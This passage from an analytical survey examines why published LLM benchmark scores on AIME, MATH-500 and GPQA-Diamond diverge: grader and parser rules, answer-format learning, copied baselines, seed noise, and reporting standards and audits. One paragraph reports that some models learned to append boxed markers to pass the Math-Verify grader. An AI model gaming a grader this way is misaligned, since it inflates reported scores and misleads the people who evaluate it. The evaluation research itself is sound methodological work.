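Hochlehnert and colleagues instead ran models afresh in two harnesses, LightEval and evalchemy. They kept the hardware and sampling settings the same, used three seeds for each, and averaged the AIME 2024 scores.

| Model | LightEval | evalchemy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 26.6 | 26.6 | 0 |
| s1.1-7B | 22.2 | 17.7 | 4.5 |

The paper describes the differences as generally 1 to 2 points. Neither gap is in that range, and the second is more than twice as large.

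Over three runs of thirty questions, s1.1-7B got 20 of 90 answers right with one harness and 16 with the other, a gap of 4.4 points. In the paper's main evaluation, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs, so the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of 2.6 points. Two equivalent harnesses would therefore differ by 4.4 points or more about 9% of the time. With two models in the comparison, the chance of at least one such gap is about one in six. The identical scores for the DeepSeek model are weak evidence too, because its results vary even more from run to run.

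Three seeds are therefore too few to tell whether the harness matters for s1.1-7B. The model averaged 19.0% over ten LightEval runs in the main evaluation, which is between the two earlier scores. Even a well-established gap wouldn't show that the graders caused it, because harnesses also differ in their prompt templates and in how they run the model. To isolate the grader, an evaluator can save one set of responses and score it with both graders. The comparison then has no sampling noise, and someone can read every response on which the graders disagree.

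### Rules in three recent papers

Three papers from the second half of 2026 show how much the rules for extracting and grading answers still vary. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) studies whether a model's confidence in its tokens predicts whether its answer is right. The other two are the papers on safety training and quantization discussed earlier.

| Paper | Test | Extraction and grading | If the harness finds no proper answer |
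|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | AIME | box, then other patterns; Math-Verify | up to three more attempts |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPQA | letter patterns, then option text | no further attempt |
| Zhou and colleagues | AIME, GPQA-Diamond | last box | left out of the diagnostic analyses |
| Athmaram and colleagues | AIME | scorer from Qwen2.5-Math | no credit |
| Athmaram and colleagues | MATH-500 | last box; Math-Verify | no credit |
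| Athmaram and colleagues | GPQA-Diamond | "flexible extraction" from lm-evaluation-harness | no credit |

Zhu and colleagues let the model retry an AIME problem if its response contains no boxed answer or is shorter than 800 characters. Suppose a model boxes an answer in 80% of its responses and 10% of the boxed answers are right. It scores 8% without retries and about 10% with three retries, because it almost always boxes an answer eventually. That two-point gain would exceed the change from 4.2% to 5.8% that the paper reports for its 3B model on AIME 2024. Retries help most when a model often fails to finish, so they can reduce a real difference between two models. Zhu and colleagues don't allow these retries on GPQA.

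Zhou and colleagues collected 660,480 responses and kept 641,173 for the analyses that relate confidence to correctness. They kept every response with a nonempty boxed answer and any other response the grader marked correct, so they dropped only wrong responses. If 75% of all responses were right, accuracy among those kept would be 77.3%. This filtering is reasonable for comparing right answers with wrong ones, but readers shouldn't treat accuracy in the filtered data as a test score. When measuring how hard each question is, they count missing answers as incorrect.

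Athmaram and colleagues use a different grader for each of the three tests. This doesn't affect comparisons between models on one test, but if a model's score drops more on GPQA-Diamond than on MATH-500, the graders may account for some of the difference. They also left three MATH-500 questions out of their paired comparisons because the reference answers couldn't be graded. The effect was tiny, with one gain changing from 22.45 to 22.6 points.

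Their graders also credit an answer that appears before a response hits the output limit. This rule more than doubled the three-bit Qwen3-4B's MATH score. On GPQA-Diamond, with one answer per question, that model scored 11.1% with the rule and 1.5% when every cut-off response counted as wrong, both far below guessing. The rule hardly affects the full-precision version, which scores 95.75% on MATH-500 with it and 95.65% without it at temperature 0.6.

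Athmaram and colleagues report a puzzlingly low full-precision GPQA-Diamond score for Qwen3-4B, 41.48% over eight runs. Chen and colleagues report 52.27% for the untreated model, apparently also over eight runs of the same 198 questions. Sampling noise can't explain an 11-point gap between eight-run averages, and cut-off responses can't either, because 99% of responses finished. The larger Qwen3-8B scored only 42.68% with the same grader, although both models did very well on MATH-500.

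An extraction rule that often fails to recognize how Qwen models state their answer letter would produce this pattern. A different prompt or order of the options might also produce it. Regrading the saved responses with a second grader would show whether extraction is the cause.

### How learning a format can look like better reasoning

A strict parser measures two abilities at once. Leaving out lucky matches, the measured score is

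score = share of responses that reach the right answer × share of those that state it in a form the parser can read

A model trained to follow instructions usually states its answer in the format the prompt asks for, so the grader can nearly always extract it. A base model is trained only to continue text. It may solve a problem and never box the result, or box the result and then invent a new problem and solve that too. A grader that takes the last boxed answer will then grade the answer to the invented problem.

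Suppose a base model reaches the right answer to 60% of the MATH-500 problems but boxes only 70% of those answers. If the grader reads only boxed answers, the model scores 42%. Reinforcement learning rewards only right answers that the grader can read, so it strongly pushes the model to box every answer. Boxing is also easier to learn than new mathematics, and it helps on every problem the model can already solve. If the trained model reaches the right answer to 61% of the problems and boxes 98% of those answers, it scores 59.8%. The reported gain is nearly 18 points, although the share of problems solved rose by only one point. Some published gains over base models may come partly from boxing more answers.

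An instruction-tuned model has much less to gain from learning the format, so the same training can look far more effective on a base model. Training can also teach habits that suit a specific grader. Gupta and Joshi mention models that learned to append \boxed{} to their responses to pass Math-Verify. If the same grader is used for training and evaluation, any benefit from such a habit carries over into the reported score.

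Strict parsing can also lower the scores of instruction-tuned models. In *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes noticed a large gap between base and instruction-tuned models in the old leaderboard's math results. The maintainers replied that the instruction-tuned models weren't following the format of the solved examples. A base model tends to copy the format of the five examples in its prompt, while a model trained to box its answers may keep boxing them. When the prompt has no examples, the base model is usually the one that misses the required format and loses points.

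Researchers can separate the two effects by scoring responses from before and after training with both a strict and a lenient grader. If most of the gain disappears under the lenient grader, the model mainly learned to present its answers. A quicker check is to track the share of responses with no readable answer, since a large drop during training suggests the same thing. Gupta and Joshi also recommend training a baseline with rewards for format alone, to measure how many points a model can gain without feedback on whether its answers are right.

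Learning the format helps people whose software needs to read the answer, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, and papers usually cite AIME and MATH-500 scores as evidence of reasoning.

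## Borrowed baseline numbers and what re-running them shows

A paper on a new training method usually reports a gain: the new model's score minus a baseline. The procedure can shift both scores. If it moves the new model's score by s_new points and the baseline by s_base, then

reported gain = true gain + s_new − s_base

where the true gain is the one a tester would find with a procedure that suits both models. If the procedure affects both models equally, the shifts cancel. A baseline that is 10 points too low adds 10 points to the gain, however many runs the researchers average.

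Researchers often copy the baseline score from another paper's table. Each paper's evaluation procedure shifts its scores, and when the procedures differ, the shifts cancel only by luck. Running the baseline again in the same harness solves that problem, but the baseline score can still be too low if the settings suit the new model and not the old one. For example, a base model that rarely boxes its answers loses points under a strict parser, and a model that loops under greedy decoding loses points at temperature 0.

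Researchers have good reasons to copy published baseline scores. A model's developers presumably knew how to run it, and 64 runs of AIME require 1,920 long responses per model. A group that re-runs a competitor's model also has little incentive to find its best settings. If a re-run scores far below the published result, the researchers should suspect their own settings first.

### Seven papers on reinforcement learning

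In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. One covered training a model on a single example, and three covered rewarding a model for being confident. Another, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues, reported large gains from rewards that had little or nothing to do with the right answer.

Chandak and his co-authors compared each paper's score for the untrained model with a score for the same model from Qwen's developers or from Hochlehnert and colleagues, whose paper Prabhu also co-wrote. They ran no models themselves. Most of the seven papers reported much lower baselines. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below the higher baseline, so testing the original model properly would have given a better result.

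They conclude that it is unclear how much these methods improve a model. Better answer parsing, the recommended temperature, a longer output limit or a few solved examples in the prompt might produce the same gains without any training.

Qwen's developers put solved examples in their prompts, while a trained model may have had none, which makes the comparison less even. Chandak and colleagues admit that this is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least raise scores more than a few solved examples do. That is a sensible standard for deciding whether the training was worth doing, but it doesn't measure what the training changed, because the trained model might do better with examples too.

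### The baseline in *Spurious Rewards*

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with six kinds of reward. Before training, the model scored about 49% on MATH-500 in their setup. Three other papers give the untrained model about 64%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, *Absolute Zero* lists 64.8% and *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists 63.6%. The last two columns of the table are derived from these baselines.

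| What the reward depended on | Reported gain | Implied final score | Lead over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answer to a single problem | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 | 70.4 | 6.1 |
| Answer format only | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

With the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to about 6. All six gains share one baseline, so the order of the rewards stays the same, and correct rewards still beat random ones by 7.4 points. But the higher baseline weakens the paper's most surprising claim, that spurious rewards nearly match correct ones, because random rewards now produce 45% of the gain from correct rewards instead of 74%.

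In the last row, training on format alone brought the model to about 65%, almost exactly what the other papers measured for it before any training. This suggests that the original setup had missed many right answers because of their format.

Shao and colleagues also found that spurious rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. That finding is consistent with either a problem with Qwen's answer format or the presence of test questions in Qwen's training data.

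### Would a better setup also raise the trained model's score?

In a public discussion of the analysis, a reader objected that it takes the trained model's score from one setup and the baseline from another, which is the same weakness as copying a baseline. A better harness might add 15 points to every model's score, in which case the original gain of 21.4 points would be correct. Checking this would require testing both the untrained and the trained model in the same harness.

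The authors agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, as far as they knew, the criticized papers had not released their trained models. They narrowed their claim to asking whether reinforcement learning is improving the model's reasoning if different generation settings can raise accuracy as much. The reader had first taken the analysis as a refutation of the seven papers, but now read it as showing that the papers gave too little evidence for their conclusions, which is as much as the authors' comparison supports.

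Other results make a uniform 15-point increase unlikely. Such an increase would raise the score of the model trained on correct rewards to about 93% on MATH-500, close to the 94.1% of DeepSeek's 7B model, which was trained on far longer worked solutions. It would also raise the score of the model trained on random rewards to nearly 86%, above the 82.9% of Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. In the harness that gave the untrained model 64.3%, these models scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. Shao and colleagues' implied score with correct rewards, 77.8%, falls within that range. The better setup therefore seems to raise the untrained model's score but leave trained models' scores roughly unchanged. The evidence is indirect because these are different trained models, but it favors a gain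 closer to 6 points than to 21.

The same reader made a second point, which received less attention. Qwen's developers report 55.4% for this base model with four solved examples, so 49% without examples seemed believable. The authors answered that the 55.4% was not comparable with a MATH-500 score because it was for the full MATH test set. But OpenAI's researchers chose the 500 problems at random from the 5,000, so a model that solves 55.4% of the full set should score within about 4 points of that on MATH-500. The choice of questions can't plausibly account for a difference of 9 points, so the procedures must have differed as well. Training with random rewards raised the score about 15 points above Qwen's own figure.

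Changing only the prompt and temperature can substantially change this model's score. Shao and colleagues had noticed that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised its MATH-500 score. Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the test with 15 seeds at several top-p values and found a similar but smaller gain. Depending on the prompt and temperature, the untrained model scored between about 58% and 74%. All of those scores are well above 49%, and the best appear to match the 70% implied for random rewards.

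### Studies that try to explain the gain

Several later papers investigate why random rewards work, but that question matters less if most of the reported gain wasn't real. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with three of the reward types. The random reward was 1 or 0 with equal probability, the inverted reward was given only for wrong answers, and the third was given for matching a wrong answer that the model itself often gave. The paper attributes unreliable results like these to test questions in the training data, and recommends using uncontaminated tests and more than one family of models.

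All three rewards were used in GRPO training, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. With random rewards, a given answer is as likely to land above the average as below it, so these changes should cancel out over many updates. GRPO also limits, or clips, how far one update can change a token's probability.

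According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over next tokens. A model with lower entropy picks its likeliest tokens more often, as it would at a lower temperature. If that accounts for part of the gain, a tester could get some of it by changing the temperature of the model before these updates. The paper also warns that low entropy can leave a model with confident but poor solutions, so it cannot replace informative rewards.

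*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its results are free of contamination because none of its training datasets are among Qwen2.5-Math's listed sources. This argument covers only the questions used for reinforcement learning. The model could still have seen the test questions during its original training.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026) accepts the gains and looks inside the model for their cause. It argues that training switches the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers, and identifies the layers involved. To find memorized questions, the researchers treated as leaked any that the model got wrong before training and right afterward.

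This method depends heavily on the baseline. If the untrained model can solve 64% of MATH-500 but scores 49% because of a poor setup, about 75 of the 500 questions are marked wrong although the model could answer them. If training then fixed only the answer format, the method would label all of them "leaked". Sampling noise would add a few more. The model may still have memorized some questions, but the researchers would need to test the untrained model several times, under settings that suit it, before calling a question leaked.

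### Re-running published training methods

Hochlehnert and colleagues had the trained models that Chandak and his co-authors lacked. They re-tested many of these models, along with the models they were trained from, in one LightEval setup with ten runs each on AIME. The next table shows AIME 2024 scores for four models trained from DeepSeek's 1.5B model by reinforcement learning. The starting model scored 28.7%, close to the 28.9% in DeepSeek's paper.

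| Model | Published score | Runs listed for it | Re-measured score | Drop | Drop ÷ standard error | Lead over starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 32 | 29.7 | 17.0 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 16 | 36.3 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 16 | 37.0 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 64 | 32.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.3 |

The standard errors assume that single runs varied as much in the original evaluations as in the new ones. If they did, II-Thought's drop is ordinary noise, DeepScaleR's would be unusual by chance, and the other two are too large to be noise.

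The number of runs listed for Open-RS3 is doubtful. Its score of 46.7% is exactly 14 of 30 questions, and only about one in 32 of the possible 32-run averages is a whole number of questions, so the score looks like the result of a single run. Even then, the drop would be 3.5 standard errors, and the starting model never got more than 13 questions right in any of the 64 runs described earlier. Choosing the best of several runs or saved versions of the model would make such a score much more likely.

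FastCuRL and DeepScaleR each lost 6 or 7 points while their starting model lost almost none, so the new setup can't simply have lowered every model's score. Both models' developers had tested them with verl, a reinforcement learning library, and the models may have adapted to its prompt or grader. The developers may also have published the version that happened to do best on AIME 2024. Re-running the finished models can't distinguish between these explanations.

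Because of these drops, a baseline copied from a paper can hide a real improvement. Suppose a new method scores 40% in the LightEval setup. It looks worse than DeepScaleR's published 43.1%, but it is 3 points ahead of DeepScaleR's score in that setup. Copied baselines can also make a method look like an improvement when it isn't one.

Hochlehnert and colleagues used the paired tests described earlier to decide which gains were real. Open-RS, STILL-3 and Light-R1 showed no significant improvement over their starting models. II-Thought improved modestly on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025. The L1 models didn't improve either, as expected, because their developers had trained them to write shorter answers. DeepScaleR and FastCuRL had significant gains on many tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues also describe a newer model, Nemotron-RR, as a robust improvement.

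The first version of the paper, from April 2025, named DeepScaleR as the only robust success and grouped FastCuRL with II-Thought. The October version assessed FastCuRL more favorably, though both versions report the same AIME 2024 score for it.

A gain that isn't statistically significant may still be real. STILL-3 scored 34.7% on AIME 2024, six points above its starting model, and was slightly ahead on four of the other five benchmarks. With only thirty questions and a threshold of 1%, a significance test can easily miss an improvement of that size.

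The paper makes a stronger claim in its opening figure, that the improvements lie within the range of scores DeepSeek's 1.5B model gets under different seeds and settings. This suggests that the methods don't significantly outperform it, but the paper's own tests contradict that for DeepScaleR and FastCuRL. A single lucky run of the starting model can reach 37%, but the model's ten-run average has a standard error of only about 1.5 points. The range in the figure is a good reason not to publish a single run, but it doesn't show that differences between averages are insignificant.

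Methods that started from base models did better in the tests. Oat-Zero, LIMR and SimpleRL-Zoo all had significant gains, especially on MATH-500 and two harder math tests. How impressive these gains look depends on the baseline model. On MATH-500, the three models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 to 15 points higher than that base model but lower than Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2024, all three beat the instruction-tuned version by 7 to 15 points. A paper could truthfully report either comparison and leave out the other.

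The largest gains came from supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions from a stronger one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, while OpenR1 and OpenThinker2, which were trained further from the same Qwen2.5 family, scored 48.3% and 53.0%. Differences in prompts, temperature or luck can't plausibly explain a gap of 36 to 41 points between models that can already state an answer. But OpenThinker2 scored lower than the original OpenThinker on MATH-500, 81.6% against 88.3%, so even a gain this large on one test doesn't guarantee progress on another.

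The two kinds of training also gave different results when the models had several attempts at each problem. In the first version of Hochlehnert and colleagues' paper, DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.2 with ten. For s1.1-7B, a supervised model, the lead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. Apparently, DeepScaleR became more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve sometimes, while s1.1-7B learned to solve more problems.

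The first version concluded that reinforcement learning did not consistently reduce the variety of a model's solutions. The October version allowed up to 128 attempts and reversed that conclusion after finding that DeepScaleR and FastCuRL scored below their starting model on pass@k.

### Developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond

Scores that large developers publish for their own models have held up much better. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA-Diamond score with its own result for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

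| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

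No difference exceeds one standard error, and the smallest p-value is 0.32. Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. The table rules out inflation on the scale of Open-RS3's 17 points.

The test is much less informative about small differences. A difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 times Epoch AI's standard error. Since the standard errors are 2.0 to 3.2 points, a developer would have to overstate a score by about 4 to 6 points for the test to detect it. Epoch AI mentions that a developer could inflate a score by majority voting, and finds no evidence of this. But voting added only about one point to o1's score on GPQA-Diamond, which is too little for this test to detect.

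The standard errors also overstate the uncertainty in this comparison. They include error from the choice of questions, most of which cancels because both sides used the same 198 questions. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on this test, which should reduce sampling noise to well under one percentage point.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is in the developers' scores. If Meta averaged 16 runs for Llama 4 Maverick, the 2.8-point difference is more than three standard errors and probably reflects a real difference in procedure. If Meta ran the test once, the difference is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

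Developers' GPQA scores may tend to be slightly higher than Epoch AI's. Six of the seven scores that developers published are higher, and the seven average 1.1 points higher, or about two questions. The eighth score, for Mistral's model, came from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed, because Mistral published no GPQA score. If developers' scores were equally likely to be higher or lower, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers may choose favorable settings, or Epoch AI's harness may miss a few right answers.

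These results are compatible with the criticism of the reinforcement-learning papers. Epoch AI checked the scores that developers report for their own flagship models, and developers have an incentive to test those models under good settings. Chandak and his co-authors looked at scores for the model that a new method was supposed to beat, and a low score for that model makes the method look better. The table suggests that copying a large developer's GPQA-Diamond score for its own model usually introduces an error of a few points at most.

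At least one discrepancy was larger. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is about 20 questions, and the later test would have flagged it easily. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different evaluation settings but couldn't say which ones, because developers often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

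Epoch AI's number isn't necessarily the better one. Epoch AI runs each model at its default temperature, asks for step-by-step reasoning without solved examples, and gives no credit unless the model states its answer as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Under this rule, Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 both averaged 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that guessed every time would score 15% if it used the right format in 60% of its responses.

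Strict scoring could explain the whole gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet only if about 15% of the model's right answers were in the wrong format. That seems high for a model of its quality, but anyone can count such answers because Epoch AI publishes the model's GPQA-Diamond responses and its score for each one.

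## Proposed reporting standards and how far they are followed

Developers often leave out the settings behind a score, so Epoch AI couldn't explain why its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed from Anthropic's by ten points. Since 2025, researchers, government institutes and a volunteer coalition have proposed standards for what evaluators should publish along with a score.

### Recommendations from researchers and government institutes

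Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend that researchers average results over many seeds and report the spread, use each model's own chat template, allow long enough outputs, run everything in a fixed software container, and publish their code, prompts and model outputs. *Evaluation is All You Need* calls on researchers to disclose all settings, re-run baselines under the same conditions as the new model, and report stable scores instead of peak ones.

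These recommendations address errors that have affected published results. Open-RS3's 46.7% on AIME 2024 probably came from one lucky run, in which case reporting an average over several runs would have prevented it. DeepScaleR's published score is 6 points above its re-measured score, and a paper that re-runs its baselines would avoid comparing its own score with the published one.

Testing models under identical conditions doesn't make the comparison fair if the conditions suit only one of them, as with the low baseline in *Spurious Rewards*. Readers also need the prompt and the extraction rule to work out why a baseline is low.

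The US government has drafted similar guidance. On January 30, 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analyzing and reporting the results. The comment period ended on March 31, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft practice by practice. The table pairs the reporting items the comment describes with errors they could reveal.

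| Item in the draft | Error it could catch |
|---|---|
| Protocol settings, including the number of trials per question | comparing one greedy run with an average of 64 sampled runs |
| Uncertainty from sampling and from the choice of questions | treating a two-point lead on thirty questions as progress |
| Results for each question as well as the total | judging a small gain without a paired test |
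| Transcripts of the responses | marking right answers wrong because the parser missed them |
| Qualified claims | describing a lead on one exam as better reasoning in general |

The draft only suggests that evaluators "consider" reporting results for each question, and it calls the release of transcripts an emerging practice. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as the prompt format. For example, an error bar on a GPQA-Diamond score doesn't cover the points a model gains when the correct answer is always A.

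The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they ran each task five times in their own study of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks). Their reason is that one agent may always fail the same tasks, which its developers can then work on, while another with the same accuracy may fail different tasks each time.

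Five runs would be too few for many comparisons on AIME, where the average of five runs of DeepSeek's 1.5B model still has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. A single minimum for every test would be either too low for AIME or wasteful for larger tests, so it makes more sense to require papers to report the number of runs and the resulting uncertainty.

Government institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, also work on common practices through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document (NAAIMES, 2026) in July. The document excludes the design of new evaluations, adversarial testing of safeguards, and problems specific to testing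 agents, for which it refers readers to the NIST draft and other guides. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it can help institutes run a test in similar ways but doesn't help readers judge whether a three-point gap between two published scores is meaningful.

### One AIME result as a record

Written guidance leaves each evaluator to decide where to put the settings, which may end up in an appendix, a code repository or a footnote to a chart. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) proposes a single machine-readable file format and a public database of results in that format. By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results from 31 kinds of sources, such as leaderboards, papers and harness logs.

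Each record has blocks for the source, the model, the generation settings and the results, plus an optional file with the individual responses. As an example, take DeepSeek's published AIME 2024 score for its 1.5B model. A contributor who had only the score and the settings that Hochlehnert and colleagues list for it could create this record:

| Block | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | kind of source | documentation |
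| Source | organization and its relation to the model | DeepSeek, first party |
| Source | harness | unknown |
| Model | identifier | deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
| Model | API provider or local software | omitted |
| Generation settings | temperature, top-p, output limit | 0.6, 0.95, 32,768 |
| Generation settings | additional details | 64 runs |
| Results | test and question file | AIME 2024, file not identified |
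| Results | metric | accuracy, 0 to 1, higher is better |
| Results | score | 0.289 |
| Results | uncertainty | omitted |
| Responses | companion file | omitted |

The source block records whether a score was copied from a paper or leaderboard ("documentation") or came directly from an evaluation run, so readers can see when a baseline was copied. It also records whether the model's developer or an outside party did the testing.

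The model block records how the evaluator accessed the model, because the same weights can give different scores through different API providers. The generation settings cover choices that affect the response, and the results block defines the metric. Naming the metric precisely can keep readers from mistaking a majority vote over 64 answers for pass@1, since "accuracy" could describe either.

The companion file has one entry for each response. For the AIME question about Aya's walk, an entry could contain the question, the reference answer 204, the model's full response, the extracted answer, the rule used to extract it, the grade, and the number of tokens. It can also record an error such as a timeout or a refusal, which helps distinguish a wrong answer from a failed request.

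Each entry can also carry a hash, a short code computed from the question text and the reference answer. If two evaluators used files named "AIME 2024", but only one file included the drawing code for diagrams, the questions with diagrams would have different hashes. A stray space also changes the hash, so a mismatch doesn't show that the difference affects the score.

The record above is valid despite its gaps. The format requires an entry for the harness but accepts "unknown", and the block of generation settings is optional. Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because stricter rules would exclude most existing results. When two sources disagree, the database keeps both results. For example, an early 65-billion-parameter Llama model has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, because the evaluators used different harnesses.

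### Flags for missing settings and diverging scores

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that reads these records, adds descriptions of the tests and models, and warns readers about problems. Despite the similar name, *EvalCards* (Ruchira Dhar and colleagues, 2025) is a format for reporting evaluations, with no database of runs or tool for monitoring published results.

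The website's reproducibility flag depends on two settings for ordinary question-and-answer tests:

flag = 1 − (temperature given) × (output limit given)

Each bracket is 1 if the record contains the setting and 0 if it doesn't, so the flag is 1 whenever either setting is missing. Records of agent tests also need entries for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent's work.

DeepSeek's record would pass this check even though it doesn't identify the harness, the question file or the prompt. The check also doesn't cover the seed, the hardware or the grader. Unflagged scores may therefore be hard to reproduce, as flagged ones are.

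The comparability flag applies when a model has at least two scores on the same test and metric, either from different organizations or from different setups. It goes up if

(highest score − lowest score) / (range of the scale) > 0.05

For a percentage score, this means a gap of more than 5 points. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is the same for every metric and does not account for sampling noise.

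That is a serious weakness for AIME. Among the 64 runs of DeepSeek's 1.5B model described earlier, 57% of pairs differ by at least two questions, or 6.7 points. Two organizations that each ran the test once with identical settings would therefore trigger the flag more often than not. On GPQA-Diamond, chance alone would trigger it for about a quarter of such pairs. If both organizations averaged 64 runs, chance would almost never trigger it on either test.

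The fixed threshold can also miss real differences. It doesn't flag a 4-point gap between two 64-run averages on AIME, even though that gap is nearly four times its standard error. It also doesn't flag a gap between 98% and 94%, although a score of 94% means three times as many errors. A threshold based on the standard error of the difference would work better, but it requires the number of runs and the spread of their scores, which most records don't include.

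The website flags a gap between two MATH-500 scores for GPT-5. LLM Stats, a site that collects published scores, lists 84.7%, while Artificial Analysis reports 98.9%. The difference is 71 of the 500 questions, which sampling noise can't explain. The two scores may come from different levels of reasoning effort, or one may be from a different set of MATH problems. Readers would have to investigate further to find the cause, because the flag doesn't identify it.

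### What the audits found

Reuel and colleagues applied the reproducibility check to 50,461 combinations of a model, a test and a metric. Of these, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Of the 213 results for GPT-5, 202 lacked at least one required setting.

One of their examples is a GPQA-Diamond result for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The software company Writer tested it in April 2026 and recorded a score of 84.34%, which matches 167 correct answers out of 198. The record lists the harness, its version and the exact copy of the question file. But the block for generation settings is empty, so a reader can't tell what temperature or output limit Writer used. The score is consistent with a single run, but the record doesn't confirm it.

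Batzner and colleagues report somewhat higher disclosure, with temperature and output limit each given for 23% of results. Their figure weights each of the 31 kinds of sources equally, so a small leaderboard with careful records counts as much as a huge collection of scores without settings. When each result counts equally instead, the API provider or other service that ran the model is unknown or missing for about 98% of results.

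Developers documented their own results less fully than outside evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues compared 180 cases in which both had reported a score for the same model and test. On average, the developers' records contained 0.0% of the required settings, and the outside evaluators' contained 16.6%. Because each case involves the same model and test, the difference can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document.

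Developers may disclose these settings despite the 0.0%. DeepSeek, for example, published the temperature, top-p and output limit for its R1 models. The database can lack a published setting if the program that collected the score copied only the number. Readers who rely on the database still don't get that setting, but a better collection program would add it without any change by the developer.

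In 94 of the 181 groups (51.9%) where several organizations reported the same metric for the same model and test, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. The paper also reports that 7.2% of all model-and-test pairs with several reporters show such a gap. However, many of these pairs, which number about 900, probably have no metric that two organizations both reported, so they can't show a disagreement. The 51.9% is therefore more useful for readers comparing two scores, but it covers a small and unusual sample, since only 1.8% of all pairs have more than one reporter.

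Some of the 94 disagreements are probably due to chance, and others may come from errors in matching names. The database uses a program to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and different names for the same metric or test. In a manual check of 200 names of each type, the program was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of tests. If it groups two different tests together, the difference between their scores looks like a disagreement. If it splits one test into two, it can hide a real disagreement.

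Llama 3.2's scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, may show the same problem with a model's name. The website lists 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact, another evaluator. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two scores may belong to different models. Without the exact model identifiers, a reader can't tell whether the gap comes from the evaluation procedure or the model's size.

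By November 2026, the live website for EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards* listed 134,652 results. Of these, 78% lacked at least one setup item, and 21% of the comparisons between organizations diverged. Both figures are lower than in June, but this isn't good evidence that evaluators have started to disclose more. The collection had grown to more than two and a half times its earlier size, so the change could come from newly added sources with better records. The website's categories ("output length" and "decoding") also may not match the paper's two settings exactly.

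Reuel and colleagues found no agent test results that recorded either the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent's work. Evaluators have less excuse for leaving out settings when they report AIME, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond scores, because these tests have fewer settings to document.

### What saved responses add

Readers can use a list of settings to explain why two scores differ, but not to remove the difference. If evaluators also publish every model response, other researchers can remove some of these differences without rerunning the models.

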